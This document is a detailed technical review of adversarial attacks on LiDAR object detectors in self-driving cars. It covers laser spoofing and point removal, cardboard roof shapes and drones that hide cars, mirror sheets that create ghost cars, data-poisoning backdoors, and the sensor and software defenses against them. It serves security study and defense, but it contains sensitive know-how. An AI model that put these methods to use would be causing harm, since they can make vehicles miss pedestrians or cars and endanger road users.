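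Cao and colleagues measured how wide a sector of points must be deleted before a detector misses an object. They used 100 vehicles and 100 pedestrians from KITTI that the detector had originally reported with high confidence, and widened the sector one degree at a time. For vehicles, PointPillars' score fell below its threshold at 6 degrees and Apollo's at 15, while deleting every point on the vehicles took 24. For pedestrians, the corresponding angles were 2, 3 and 8 degrees. An attack by You and colleagues targets the parts of a car that matter most to the network. On cars 5 to 8 m ahead, disturbing 30 one-degree slices chosen this way reduced PointPillars' recall to zero, compared with 50 slices chosen at random. In road tests, however, Sato and colleagues found that HFR had to remove about 95% of the pedestrian's points before the detector reliably failed, so the share of points an attacker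 must remove depends on the detector and the object.

A partly erased car still leaves some points for a defense to examine, but a defense designed to reject fake objects can make the car easier to hide. CARLO, the occlusion check by Sun and colleagues, rejects detections that look like sparse fakes. When Cao and colleagues ran it on PointPillars' detections, it sometimes rejected a real car that had lost most of its points. As a result, the attacker needed to erase 8.0 degrees on average to hide a vehicle, compared with 8.8 without CARLO.

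Once every point in a sector is gone, purification has no points to work from, and any car it drew there would be a guess. After HFR the sector contains points, but *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes them as nearly random noise from which the scene cannot be recovered. A defense that searches for unreported points in front of a shadow, the empty region behind a solid object, also fails when there are no points to find. It caught none of the fully erased objects in tests by Cao and colleagues.

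A laser that removes a car's points from a scan also removes points from the road, curbs and buildings in the same directions, so the attack may be detectable from the gap it leaves. Cao and colleagues sorted all points by horizontal angle and raised an alarm at any gap wider than 1 degree. This detected all 3,000 simulated attacks and raised no alarm on 99.98% of about 7,480 unattacked KITTI scans, taking 7.9 milliseconds per scan. It also correctly classified all 686 of their own VLP-16 scans, 611 of which were attacked. At ten scans a second, a 0.02% false alarm rate means about seven false alarms an hour. Requiring gaps in several consecutive scans might reduce this.

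The check looks for a gap in the angles, but HFR scatters false points through the sector, so the gap may never appear. A-HFR can limit its attack to part of the vertical field, and the remaining beams could then fill in the missing angles. Sato and colleagues think the random scatter would be easy to detect, for example by measuring its entropy (disorder), but they did not test this.

Either alarm would show that a sector is unreliable, but not whether it contains a car. Sato and colleagues suggest that the vehicle slow down in that case, as human drivers do when they cannot see. An attacker could then use the laser to slow or stop traffic, much as they could with a ghost, but the vehicle would be less likely to hit an object it could not detect.

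## How can physical objects hide a car?

An odd load on a car's roof can make a detector miss the car, even though most or all of the car's points stay in the scan. The detector scores the whole pattern of points, and the load changes that pattern. In PointPillars, for example, a roof load falls into the same vertical pillars as the car beneath it, so a few added points can replace features that would have come from the car's own points. Training scans rarely include cars with furniture on the roof, so the network has little chance to learn to ignore such loads.

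An early attack hid only the object that the attacker added. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes shapes with 50 cm edges that Apollo missed in 32 of 45 cases (71%) when the attacker had white-box access. The team also reported that a 3D-printed shape misled the LiDAR system of a moving car. Later researchers used small objects to hide an entire car.

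### One shape for every roof

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, looked for a single shape that would hide any car carrying it. The shape is a mesh, a closed surface of 320 triangles that meet at 162 corners, or vertices. An optimizer starts with a sphere and moves the vertices, keeping each within 0.7 m of the center along each horizontal axis and 0.5 m vertically.

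The program tests a candidate shape on thousands of cars from KITTI. It fits a 3D car model to each car's points to find the roof, places the mesh there, calculates where the LiDAR's rays would hit it, and adds those points to the scan. It leaves the car's own points unchanged. The optimizer then lowers

L = Σ −IoU(y\*, y) · log(1 − s) + λ · L_smooth,

where the sum covers every candidate box y that overlaps the true box y\* by more than 0.1 and has a score s above 0.1. A candidate with an overlap of 0.8 and a score of 0.9 adds 1.84 to the sum, and only 0.18 once its score has fallen to 0.2.

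L_smooth penalizes vertices that stick out from their neighbors. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) explains that smoothness is used because it is difficult to test directly whether someone could build a mesh.

Some detectors block the calculation of gradients. PIXOR, for instance, does so because it only records whether a small cell contains a point. To attack these detectors, Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the detector's outputs. In each round, it keeps the best of 16 meshes and breeds the others with random changes. On a PIXOR variant that allows both methods, it did about as well as the gradient-based attack.

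The best shapes hid 80.9% of cars from that variant, 77.3% from the original PIXOR, 57.5% from PointPillars and 32.3% from PointRCNN. The often-cited 80% therefore applies to one type of detector. The optimizer's starting sphere had little effect, so shape mattered more than bulk. Tu and colleagues counted only cars that the detector had found before the attack. However, they required an overlap of 0.7 for a detection, so some "hidden" cars may still have been detected with a slightly misplaced box.

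They also tested everyday objects against PIXOR, first unmodified and then with each vertex moved by at most 3 cm, which left the objects recognizable to people. The last column gives the success rate after they retrained PIXOR on scans with random shapes on car roofs.

| Object on the roof | Unmodified | Modified by up to 3 cm | Modified, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% | 12.4% |
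| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% | 19.6% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% | 7.3% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% | 11.5% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% | 14.0% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% | 6.6% |

The first column is a safety problem even without an attacker, since an ordinary canoe made PIXOR lose about a quarter of the cars.

Retraining worked much better here than it did against the ghosts Sun and colleagues made with lasers. The free-form shape's success rate fell from 77.3% to 14.4%, even though Tu and colleagues optimized a new shape against the retrained detector. Accuracy on clean KITTI scans rose slightly, from an AP of 74.37 to 74.92. A car with an object on its roof is still a real car, so the network can learn to accept it without learning to reject real cars that return few points. They retrained only one detector, and all their results come from simulated objects in recorded scans.

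### Shapes that survive a real scan

A shape designed digitally often fails when a real LiDAR scans it. The optimizer changes the shape by moving its vertices, but a real beam almost always hits the surface between them. On a spiky shape, points a few centimeters apart can be at very different distances from the sensor, and the beams hit different points whenever the object moves closer or farther away.

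*AE-Morpher* (Shenchen Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds the shape to reduce this error. It simulates scans of an object made with Tu's method from several distances, and at each distance finds the smallest set of points that still fools the detector. These points identify the vertices that matter. It then extends each of those vertices into a flat strip facing the LiDAR, joins the strips in each row into a folded surface, and stacks the rows in layers. Because the strips are flat, a beam that moves up or down slightly still returns nearly the same distance. The attacker has to know the LiDAR's angular resolution and mounting position, which are both easy to find out.

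They made 200 shapes for each detector, all of which worked digitally at 15 m, and placed them on the back of a car in a driving simulator. At 15 m, 46% of the original shapes still hid the car from PointPillars, compared with 84% of the rebuilt ones. At 16 m, the figures were 34.5% and 41%. In a second simulation, a car running Apollo drove from 20 m to 2 m behind the target. Five rebuilt shapes hid the target in 82% to 91% of frames, compared with 65% to 73% for the originals. Five shapes are a small sample, and the sharp drop at 16 m in the first test suggests they may not be typical.

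The rebuilt shapes were also smaller, with an average area of 0.9 m² seen from behind, compared with 2.8 m² for the originals. The rear of a car 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high has an area of only 2.4 m².

Shenchen Zhu and colleagues then cut two shapes from cardboard, each for less than $15, and tested them outdoors on real cars with a 16-beam LiDAR and PointPillars. In a night test, they put a shape on the roof of a Toyota Levin and moved the LiDAR slowly toward the car from 12 m away. The detector missed the car in 71.4% of frames, but detected it every time with a plain piece of cardboard on the roof instead. In a daytime test with a shape on the trunk lid of another car, the detector missed the car in 80.8% of frames between 12 m and 3 m.

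The comparison with plain cardboard is good evidence that the shape caused the misses. But the team estimates that a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 15 m to brake. At the same braking rate, a car can stop within 12 m only if it is travelling at about 45 km/h or less, so the tests do not cover the distances at which a faster car would have to start braking. The detector also found the car in more than a quarter of the nighttime frames. At ten scans a second, that is nearly three detections a second on average, which might be enough for a tracker to keep following the car.

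### Ordinary objects in the right places

In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, Yi Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for where to place objects to hide a car, instead of what shape to make them. Detectors learn what a car looks like from where its points are, so a few points in the wrong places, especially near the car's edges, can distort its outline. Any object that reflects laser light can add such points.

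The AdvLo attack needs only the detector's outputs and scans from a LiDAR similar to the victim's. It first picks 20 to 50 random positions in a space 4 m long, 4 m wide and 1 m high above the car, adds a point at each, and records the car's highest remaining confidence score. It repeats this 1,000 times and keeps the sets of positions that lower the score most.

The second step removes positions that contribute little. AdvLo repeatedly deletes four positions at random and checks how far the score recovers. For each position, it multiplies the drop in score caused by the position's whole set by the average recovery when that position was among those deleted, and it ranks the positions by this product. It then rebuilds the set from the highest-ranked position down, keeping only positions that lower the score further.

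The team tested AdvLo on PIXOR with 200 KITTI frames, each with one target car. Starting from 50 positions per set, AdvLo hid the car in 93% of frames and needed 5.3 positions on average. Starting from 20, it hid the car in 77% of frames and needed about three positions. The team represented each object by four points, so about 21 points were enough to hide a car. Shifting the objects by up to 40 cm made almost no difference, which matters for objects that hover or move in the wind.

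Yi Zhu and colleagues counted a car as hidden when no box that overlapped it by more than 0.1 scored above 0.7. The overlap rule makes it harder for an attack to succeed, because even a badly placed box counts as a detection. But the confidence threshold makes it easier, since a car detected with a score of 0.69 counts as hidden. Shenchen Zhu and colleagues used the default threshold of 0.1 for PointPillars. The 93% figure would probably be lower with a lower confidence threshold.

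In a real-world test, the team hid a car with two commercial drones hovering at the chosen positions and reported an 88.5% success rate as the victim vehicle drove forward. The drones can fly away afterwards, but they have to keep pace with the target car if it moves.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues report that cardboard and traffic signs placed on the road can hide a vehicle from LiDAR segmentation models. These models label each point instead of drawing boxes around objects, so the result does not carry over directly to detectors.

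Water mist and smoke may hide a car. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection*, recorded both around a parked vehicle with a 32-beam LiDAR and trained a network to generate similar clouds of points. They added the generated clouds to cars in recorded scans and kept only the nearest point in each direction, as a real LiDAR would. Across six detectors on KITTI, 86% to 95% of mist attacks and 76% to 91% of smoke attacks succeeded. On nuScenes, success rates ranged from 81% to 93%. Mist and smoke also block some of the car's own points, so this attack partly resembles using a laser to remove them. The team chose the placement and density that worked best for the attacker, and a real cloud would be much harder to control.

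An attacker who can tamper with the training data can choose the object in advance. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a common object to some cars in the training scans and changes those cars' labels. The trained detector then works normally until that object, the trigger, appears. *BALiDAR* (2022), *MOBA* (2026) and *Mirage* (2026) use backdoor attacks on LiDAR detectors, and *MOBA* reports a success rate of 93.5%. The trigger need not look strange, and tests on clean scans would not reveal the backdoor. But the attacker has to get poisoned scans into the training set, which is much harder than putting cardboard on a car's roof. Developers who train on data collected or labeled by others are the most exposed.

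### A mirror that looks like a car

A flat object can also cause the opposite error, the detection of a car that does not exist. In the Shadow Hack attack, described in *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025), a mirror sheet laid flat on the road reflects the LiDAR's pulses away from the sensor. This leaves an empty patch in the scan that resembles the shadow behind a solid object, and some detectors report a car there.

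The weakness comes from KITTI's labels, which include cars that the LiDAR barely reached or missed completely. Of 28,242 labeled cars, 332 have no points in their boxes and 2,820 have ten or fewer. A detector trained on these labels can learn that an empty patch of a certain shape is a car.

The team chose the patch in a simulator by trying trapezoids of different widths and counting how often PointPillars reported a car 7 to 17 m away. The best small shape was 5 m long, 1.4 m wide at one end and 1.6 m at the other. Mirror sheets removed 96.5% to 99.8% of the points on average across five LiDARs. Infrared-absorbing cloth worked well on only one of them.

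In simulation, PointPillars detected the ghost almost every time at 11 to 21 m. For the physical test, the team laid a mirror sheet on a road and recorded 50 frames at each of five distances with a stationary 64-beam LiDAR.

| Distance to the mirror | PointPillars reports a car | SECOND-IoU reports a car |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0% | 0% |
| 10 m | 100% | 98% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% |
| 20 m | 0% | 12% |
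| 25 m | 0% | 0% |

The ghost therefore appears only within a narrow range. A car moving at 50 km/h covers the 5 m between the two successful distances in about 0.4 seconds, or four scans. The ghost could still trigger hard braking, because the team gives 18 m as the braking distance at that speed. They did not test a moving vehicle.

The attack never worked on PointRCNN, and it failed against PointPillars models trained on nuScenes or Lyft data, whose labels include only cars with LiDAR points. When Kobayashi and colleagues relabeled KITTI by a similar rule, the attack became much less effective. They argue that developers still need labels for fully hidden cars so the software can keep track of them.

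Their defense, BBValidator, takes each box the detector reports, raises its bottom slightly to exclude road points, counts the points left inside, and rejects the box if there are too few. With the bottom raised by 5 cm and a minimum of eight points, it rejected the ghost in all 111 attacked frames. The AP on clean KITTI scans was 77.29 without the check, and adding it changed the AP by no more than 0.013 at any setting they tried.

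This check takes little computation and is effective against a ghost with nothing in it. An attacker who knew the rule could try placing a low object on the mirror to return eight or more points, which the team did not test. Like CARLO, the check could also make a partly erased car easier to hide. In the team's tests, higher minimums occasionally made PointPillars miss real cars.

### Compared with lasers

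Cardboard and mirrors are far cheaper than a laser spoofer, and once in place they need no electronics, aiming or operator. Randomized timing and pulse fingerprinting, the sensor's own protections, do not stop them because the LiDAR receives true echoes of its own pulses.

The attacker has to get the object onto the car that is to disappear, or lay the mirror in the lane without being noticed, whereas a roadside laser can target any passing car without touching it. Rain spoils the mirror's effect, and a shape or position found for one detector may fail on another. The objects are visible, but people may not worry about them. In a survey of 25 people by Shenchen Zhu and colleagues, 84% did not think the cardboard could cause a crash.

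The road evidence is also stronger for lasers than for physical objects. Sato and colleagues used lasers to hide a pedestrian from a car approaching at 60 km/h. The cardboard shapes worked on real cars, but only with a LiDAR moved slowly over 12 m. The mirror worked on a real road, but with a stationary LiDAR. Of the tests that hid a car, the drone test was the closest to normal driving.

Objects also leave more evidence for a defender to use. The points they add remain in the scan, where a defense can try to find and remove them. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a defense intended to do this fast enough for driving. The hidden car still blocks the laser, and *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) describes a way to find such cars from the shadows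 they cast.

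## Which detectors are most easily fooled, and why?

Newer detectors are more accurate on clean scans than the ones in most attack papers, and many combine several frames. Zhang and colleagues found that these detectors resist removal attacks better, but not other attacks. In their benchmark, ATLAS, the detectors that lost the fewest real cars to a laser also tended to report the most ghosts.

### How ATLAS simulates a laser

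The benchmark uses 195 Waymo driving sequences of about 20 seconds each. Zhang and colleagues attacked every second block of 32 frames, so 32 clean frames precede each attack. They made twelve attacked versions of the data, six with ghosts and six with points removed.

The ghosts come from a library of Waymo LiDAR recordings of real cars. Each recording includes the points' intensities and the gaps left by distance and occlusion. To make a ghost, the program picks one recording, rotates it by up to 11 degrees and places it on the road 15 to 20 m ahead, at most 3 m to either side. Each ghost has 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points.

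The program then determines which of these points a LiDAR could have recorded. It divides the scan into about 170,000 rays, matching those of the Waymo sensor, and compares the distances along each ray. If a false point lies behind every real return on its ray, the program discards it. If the false point lies in front, it replaces the real returns, though in 1% of cases the program keeps the nearest one as a second echo. A ghost therefore removes the road and buildings behind its points from the scan, as a real car would.

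Zhang and colleagues placed the ghosts in two ways. Some keep the same distance and direction from the victim car for all 32 frames, as if the attacker were driving alongside. Others stay at one spot in the world, like a parked car, and the victim drives toward them until they are 15 to 20 m away in the last frame. At 36 km/h, a ghost of this second kind is about 31 m farther away in the first frame than in the last.

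For removal, the program follows one real vehicle through the block and deletes points in a sector centered on it, 16 degrees high and 10 to 60 degrees wide. The share of points it deletes follows the A-HFR results for the AT128 (100% at 20 degrees, 90% at 60). The simulated laser fails to fire in some frames, at a rate that depends on distance. The success rates exclude those frames, so they overstate how steadily an attacker could hide a car over the full 3.2 seconds.

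### Several frames help against removal but not against ghosts

The table lists the nine detectors from least to most accurate on clean scans. The ghosts are those that are fixed in the world and have 500–1,000 points.

| Detector | Frames used | Clean mAP | Ghosts reported | Cars lost, 20° sector | Cars lost, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
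| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

MSF-8f reported 54% of the ghosts and CenterPoint 32%. When the laser left only a tenth of the points in a 60-degree sector, CenterPoint lost 77% of the cars and PTT 50%. The number of frames a detector uses seems to matter more than its accuracy on clean scans, although Zhang and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off between that accuracy and resistance to ghosts. The five single-frame detectors all reported 32% to 37% of these ghosts, though their clean mAP ranged from 65.7 to 74.0. CenterPoint-4f is much less accurate than DSVT on clean scans, but it reported more ghosts and lost fewer cars.

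A likely reason is that CenterPoint-4f overlays four sweeps. This gives up to four times as many points to a ghost that stands still in the world, and also to a real car that the laser has only partly erased. MSF and PTT inherit this behavior because both use earlier frames to refine the boxes that CenterPoint-4f proposes. Four of the nine detectors share a first stage, so the trend is less general than a count of nine suggests.

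Using more frames hardly helped when the laser removed every point. At 20 degrees, eight of the nine detectors lost at least 99% of the cars. The multi-frame detectors do better in the last column because a wide attack leaves some points behind.

Ghosts that kept pace with the victim car fooled the detectors less often. When these ghosts had the most points, CenterPoint detected 10% of them and MSF-8f detected 39%. They stay 15 to 20 m away, where a real car returns several hundred points, so gaps in their point pattern may be more obvious than in a ghost that first appears farther away.

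LoGoNet combines LiDAR with camera images, but it still reported 37% of the world-fixed ghosts, even though the cameras showed an empty road where each one stood. It uses the images to enrich the LiDAR features and does not check whether the two sensors agree. A higher confidence threshold would not remove the problem, since for most detectors at least a fifth of the reported ghosts scored above 0.7.

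### The overlap rule could produce part of this pattern

The 0.7 IoU rule in ATLAS understates the success of ghost attacks and overstates the success of removal attacks. It also affects how detectors compare. If two detectors respond to an attack in the same way, the one that places its boxes more accurately will have more ghosts that pass the threshold, and more of the real cars it still finds will pass too. It will look easier to fool with ghosts and harder to fool by removal, which is what Zhang and colleagues observed for their strongest detectors. MSF and PTT were designed to refine boxes, so this could explain part of the difference. Scoring the same predictions with a looser threshold would show how much, but the published success rates use only 0.7.

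### Multi-frame detectors depend mostly on the newest frame

Zhang and colleagues also measured the attack's success rate frame by frame. Under a 40-degree removal attack, CenterPoint-4f lost about 47% of the targets in the first attacked frame, although the three earlier frames in its memory were clean. By the fourth attacked frame, when all four frames were corrupted, it lost about 90%. In the first clean frame after the attack, it lost about 15%, even though the other three frames were still corrupted.

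Similarly, PTT's rate dropped from about 85% to 10% as soon as one clean frame arrived, even though 31 corrupted frames remained in its history. The newest frame therefore matters more than all the older ones together. The older frames also matter, since the rate for CenterPoint-4f nearly doubled as its memory filled with attacked scans.

The 0.7 rule may also exaggerate the loss in the first attacked frame. If the target is moving, the points from earlier frames show where it used to be. If the detector relied on those points to locate a 3.9 m long car that moves 1 m between frames, its box would have an IoU of only 2.9/4.9, or 0.59. The benchmark would count the car as hidden, although the detector had reported it one meter from its true position.

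A detector finds the car again almost as soon as the laser stops, which is reassuring for a driver. But it cannot rely on its memory to keep detecting a fully erased car during an attack that lasts several seconds.

### Does pasting cars into training scans cause the ghosts?

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the common practice of pasting recorded cars into training scans makes detectors easier to fool. A typical driving scene contains few cars, so the extra examples make the network more accurate on clean scans. But a pasted car can look physically impossible, because it stands where a wall should block the laser or has too few points for its distance. Training rewards the network for detecting it anyway, and a fake car injected by an attacker looks much the same.

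The explanation is plausible and fits the earlier finding by Sun and colleagues that detectors report a car copied to an impossible position. The direct test would be to train the same detector with and without pasted cars, then attack both versions. Zhang and colleagues instead tested a different change, a module called Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT).

LOT works at the start of the detector. It reads the scan sector by sector, predicts which parts of the next sector should contain objects, and averages that prediction with what the sensor recorded. It then discards the cells with low scores. The researchers added LOT to PHiM, which already processes scans in sectors, and trained PHiM with and without it on 5% of the Waymo training data.

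With LOT, clean mAP rose from 49.0 to 54.3. Removal attacks succeeded less often in all six settings, though their success rate fell by at most 4.6 percentage points. Ghost attacks succeeded more often in five of the six settings, and their success rate rose by an average of 2.4 points across all six.

Zhang and colleagues argue that errors building up over time cannot explain the extra ghosts, because LOT uses only one frame. They conclude that the result supports the other explanation, pasted cars. The evidence is weak because LOT made the detector more accurate in general, which might have made it more likely to report anything that looks like a car. The experiment also cannot show whether memory makes MSF or PTT more prone to ghosts, since LOT doesn't use earlier frames.

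Training on pasted cars could explain why every detector in the table reported at least some ghosts. But if all nine were trained this way, as is common, something else must make the multi-frame ones report more.

### Detectors rely on a car's edges

You et al. mapped which parts of a car matter most to a detector by moving the car's points in 25 steps from a reference position to their true positions. At each step they calculated how strongly a small movement of each point would change the detector's output, then summed over all steps to get each point's contribution. They placed these contributions on an overhead grid of roughly 10 cm cells and added up the grids for many cars 5 to 8 m ahead.

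The edges of the car contributed most to detection, and parts of the center counted against it. PointPillars relied most on the left corner, while SECOND relied on an L shape along two sides.

An attacker can use a map of the evidence a detector relies on to choose which directions to disturb. Disturbing the 20 most important one-degree slices for each car in nuScenes hid 96.6% of the cars from PointPillars. Simulated versions of two earlier laser attacks hid 78.3% and 73.5% with the same number of slices. Those attacks were a weak comparison because they disturbed the center of the car, where the map shows the least useful evidence. For pedestrians in KITTI, disturbing three well-chosen slices hid 97%, compared with about 74% for the earlier attacks.

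The maps also worked on detectors other than the ones used to make them. With 30 slices, a map made with PointPillars hid 94.8% of cars from SECOND, while SECOND's own map hid 88.1%. An attacker could therefore prepare a map on a public detector and use it against an unknown one. However, the evidence covers only two old detectors with similar designs, and all the attacks were simulated, although they kept every moved point on its original laser ray.

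### Moving points by a few centimeters

Digital attacks edit recorded points, often using the detector's gradients to find the changes that would increase its errors most. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) tested eight detectors this way on KITTI and Waymo. The attacks shifted every point by up to 10 cm, deleted up to 2% of the points, or added a few hundred. Shifting was generally the strongest attack, and detectors that group points into voxels withstood it better than detectors such as PointRCNN that process individual points.

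Part of the reason is that the attack suits voxels badly. Most voxel detectors begin by averaging the N points in a cell:

f = (1/N) · Σ pᵢ

When a detector averages the N points in a cell into a feature f, the gradient of its error L is the same for every point in the cell, (1/N) · ∂L/∂f. The attack therefore has to move them all together. A small shift can also push a point into the next cell, which changes the grouping the shifts were planned for. On KITTI, shifting points by up to 7 cm raised SECOND's mAP to 103% of its clean value.

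Zhang, Hou and Yuan then moved the points in the opposite direction. The table shows SECOND's mAP after shifts of up to 10 cm, as a share of its clean value.

| Width of a voxel | Points moved as calculated | Points moved the opposite way |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 93.8% | 70.8% |
| 10 cm | 101.1% | 74.2% |
| 16 cm | 93.6% | 97.4% |
| 20 cm | 89.6% | 101.8% |

With small voxels, the reversed attack did far more damage. SECOND seemed robust partly because the original attack used the wrong direction, and an attacker who knows the detector could try both.

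More recent results confirm that voxel detectors are vulnerable to such shifts. Chandorkar and colleagues compared two voxel detectors, CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D, with two pillar detectors, PointPillars and its successor PillarNeSt. Their attacks lower a combination of the detector's class probability and its estimate of the box's accuracy. The table shows how much AP for cars on nuScenes fell relative to clean scans.

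| Detector | Cells | Points shifted | Points added | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Voxels | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxels | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| PillarNeSt | Pillars | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| PointPillars | Pillars | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% |

Voxel detectors were much more vulnerable than pillar detectors to shifted points, but much less vulnerable to added ones. On Waymo, shifting points cut the average precision (AP) of both voxel detectors by about 90%, compared with 9.4% for PointPillars. Shifting worked about as well on objects within 20 m as on distant ones, so the larger number of points on nearby objects did not protect them.

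PointPillars may be vulnerable to added points because it keeps only the largest value of each feature. PillarNeSt, which combines the largest value with the average, lost less accuracy, but it differs from PointPillars in other ways too. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that voxel detectors have memorized the fine shape of cars in the training data, but they did not test this separately.

Zhang, Hou and Yuan concluded that the pillar encoding makes PointPillars more vulnerable to shifted points, but in the newer study PointPillars was the least affected of the four detectors. The two studies used different attacks and datasets, so neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a detector by itself.

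### Which of these edits could happen on a road?

These digital attacks move points in any direction, whereas spoofing can only move a point along its laser ray. Even along the ray, moving a point by 1 cm requires changing the light's arrival time by 67 trillionths of a second. The best laser spoofers place points only to within about 10 cm, which is the largest shift in the 2022 study.

Removing individual points from across the whole scan is equally unrealistic, because a laser attack affects a continuous sector. Adding points is more feasible, but only if each new point replaces any point it would have blocked. Moving or deleting points along selected rays, as in the frustum study, is closer to what laser attacks have done.

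Zhang, Hou and Yuan argue that their edits could occur without an attacker, because sensor errors and rain displace points, dark surfaces leave gaps, and other LiDARs add stray returns. Such errors do occur, but they aren't chosen to do the most harm. A detector can tolerate 10 cm of random noise and still fail when every point moves in the worst possible direction.

### Do ten added points hide a car?

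*LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is a black-box attack that searches for a few points that would make a detector miss an object or misclassify it. It uses a genetic algorithm, as Tu and colleagues did for some of their roof shapes, but starts from 20 random sets of points near the target. It sometimes accepts a worse set, which helps the search avoid getting stuck. After each success, it also tries to move the points closer to the target and to each other, so that someone could print them as one small object.

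The table shows the success rates for cars at KITTI's middle difficulty level. PV-RCNN++ is a later version of PV-RCNN.

| Points added | PointRCNN | PointPillars | PV-RCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 71% | 32% |
| 10 | 91% | 87% | 73% |
| 20 | 95% | 100% | 87% |
| 40 | 98% | 100% | 91% |

The team then printed objects no larger than 20 cm on each side. Indoors, they caused errors in 75% to 90% of cases, depending on the detector, while a flowerpot and a box of similar size did so in at most 15%. Outdoors, an object beside a bicycle worked more than 85% of the time when the LiDAR was 6.3 to 7.3 m away and faced it directly. At 36 km/h, a car crosses that 1 m range in a tenth of a second, the time of one scan. In simulation, the success rate also fell sharply once the object turned more than 10 degrees. The object would therefore be much less reliable in front of a moving car.

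As published, the simulated scanning procedure also keeps points that a real LiDAR could not detect, because it records a point wherever a ray crosses the printed object's surface, including the far side. The physical tests avoid this problem, but they were small.

Chandorkar and colleagues ran the same attack on their four detectors and found almost no effect, with AP usually falling by less than 2.6%. Only PointPillars appears in both studies, and Chen and colleagues reported that ten points fooled it for 93% of moderately difficult cars on nuScenes. In Chandorkar and colleagues' later test, its AP for cars did not fall. Its confidence scores did not fall either, so a difference in thresholds cannot explain the gap. Chandorkar and colleagues trained their own copy of PointPillars, and the two searches may have used different budgets. The 90% success rates therefore need an independent test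 on the same trained models before anyone relies on them.

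## Can the sensor reject or repair false returns?

Many newer LiDARs randomize their firing times or fingerprint their pulses. Both features make laser attacks harder, but attackers have found ways around them. A third approach, still experimental, keeps the sensor's raw signal and removes the attack pulses from it.

### Firing at random times

To draw a fake car, a spoofer has to know when the LiDAR will fire. A sensor with randomized timing varies the gap between its pulses. If a pulse leaves 20 nanoseconds later than the attacker expected, the sensor measures a delay for the false echo that is 20 nanoseconds too short, and places the point 3 m closer than the attacker intended. The next point gets a different error, so the fake car's points spread out along the laser rays.

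Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine commercial LiDARs in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, which also introduced the high-frequency removal (HFR) attack. Five newer sensors (the Ouster OS1-32, Livox Horizon, Intel RealSense L515, Leddar Pixell and Robosense Helios) randomized their timing, while the Hesai XT32 used pulse fingerprinting instead. Three older Velodyne sensors had neither protection.

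The team measured injection on seven of these sensors and could form a shape of their choice only on the old VLP-16, where they placed about 6,500 points. The VLP-32c has predictable timing, but it fires two lasers at once, so the false points always came in pairs at the same distance. On the newer sensors, firing pulses without matching the sensor's timing still created false points (over 19,000 on the Horizon), but at random distances.

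To test whether a detector would still mistake such points for a car, the researchers simulated a fake car 0 to 14 m ahead in a KITTI scene. They shifted its points by the random errors they had estimated for each sensor, and counted an attack as successful if any box the detector reported overlapped the fake car at all. The table shows the success rates against PointPillars, trained on four different datasets.

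| LiDAR | Simulated random shift | KITTI | Waymo | Apollo | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 100% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Helios | 1.5 m (standard deviation) | 2% | 26% | 48% | 100% |
| L515 | 7.5 m (standard deviation) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Horizon | Up to 45 m | 39% | 7% | 0% | 100% |
| OS1-32 | Up to 58 m | 47% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| Pixell | Up to 191 m | 60% | 36% | 1% | 100% |

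Randomized timing protected the Apollo model well on most sensors but did not protect the nuScenes model, which can detect a car from as few as ten points. The protection therefore depends heavily on which detector is used.

Sato and colleagues advise manufacturers to randomize as much as possible, but the results in the KITTI column do not support this. The Helios, which had the smallest shifts, did far better than the Pixell, which had the largest. The mirror attack by Kobayashi and colleagues may explain why. PointPillars trained on KITTI can report a car in an empty patch of road, and large shifts would leave such a patch where the attacker tried to place the fake car.

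The simulated shifts also appear to be about twice as large as they should be. The Helios varied its firing times with a standard deviation of 5 nanoseconds, which moves a point by 0.75 m, not 1.5 m.

### Marking the pulses

Pulse fingerprinting, which accepts only paired echoes with the right gap between them, worked much better against the HFR attack than randomized timing did. HFR removed 78% of the points in the attacked sector on the VLP-16, 80% on the Horizon and 91% on the L515, but only 2.1% on the XT32, which uses fingerprinting. In a simulator, Apollo then drove at 40 km/h toward a stopped car, ten times for each setting. When the attack began 18 m from the car, Apollo crashed in all ten runs with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios. With the XT32 it never crashed, wherever the attack began.

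Those crash results predate A-HFR, an attack that Sato and colleagues used to get past the XT32's fingerprint check. Fingerprinting in its current form therefore does not reliably protect a sensor against removal attacks.

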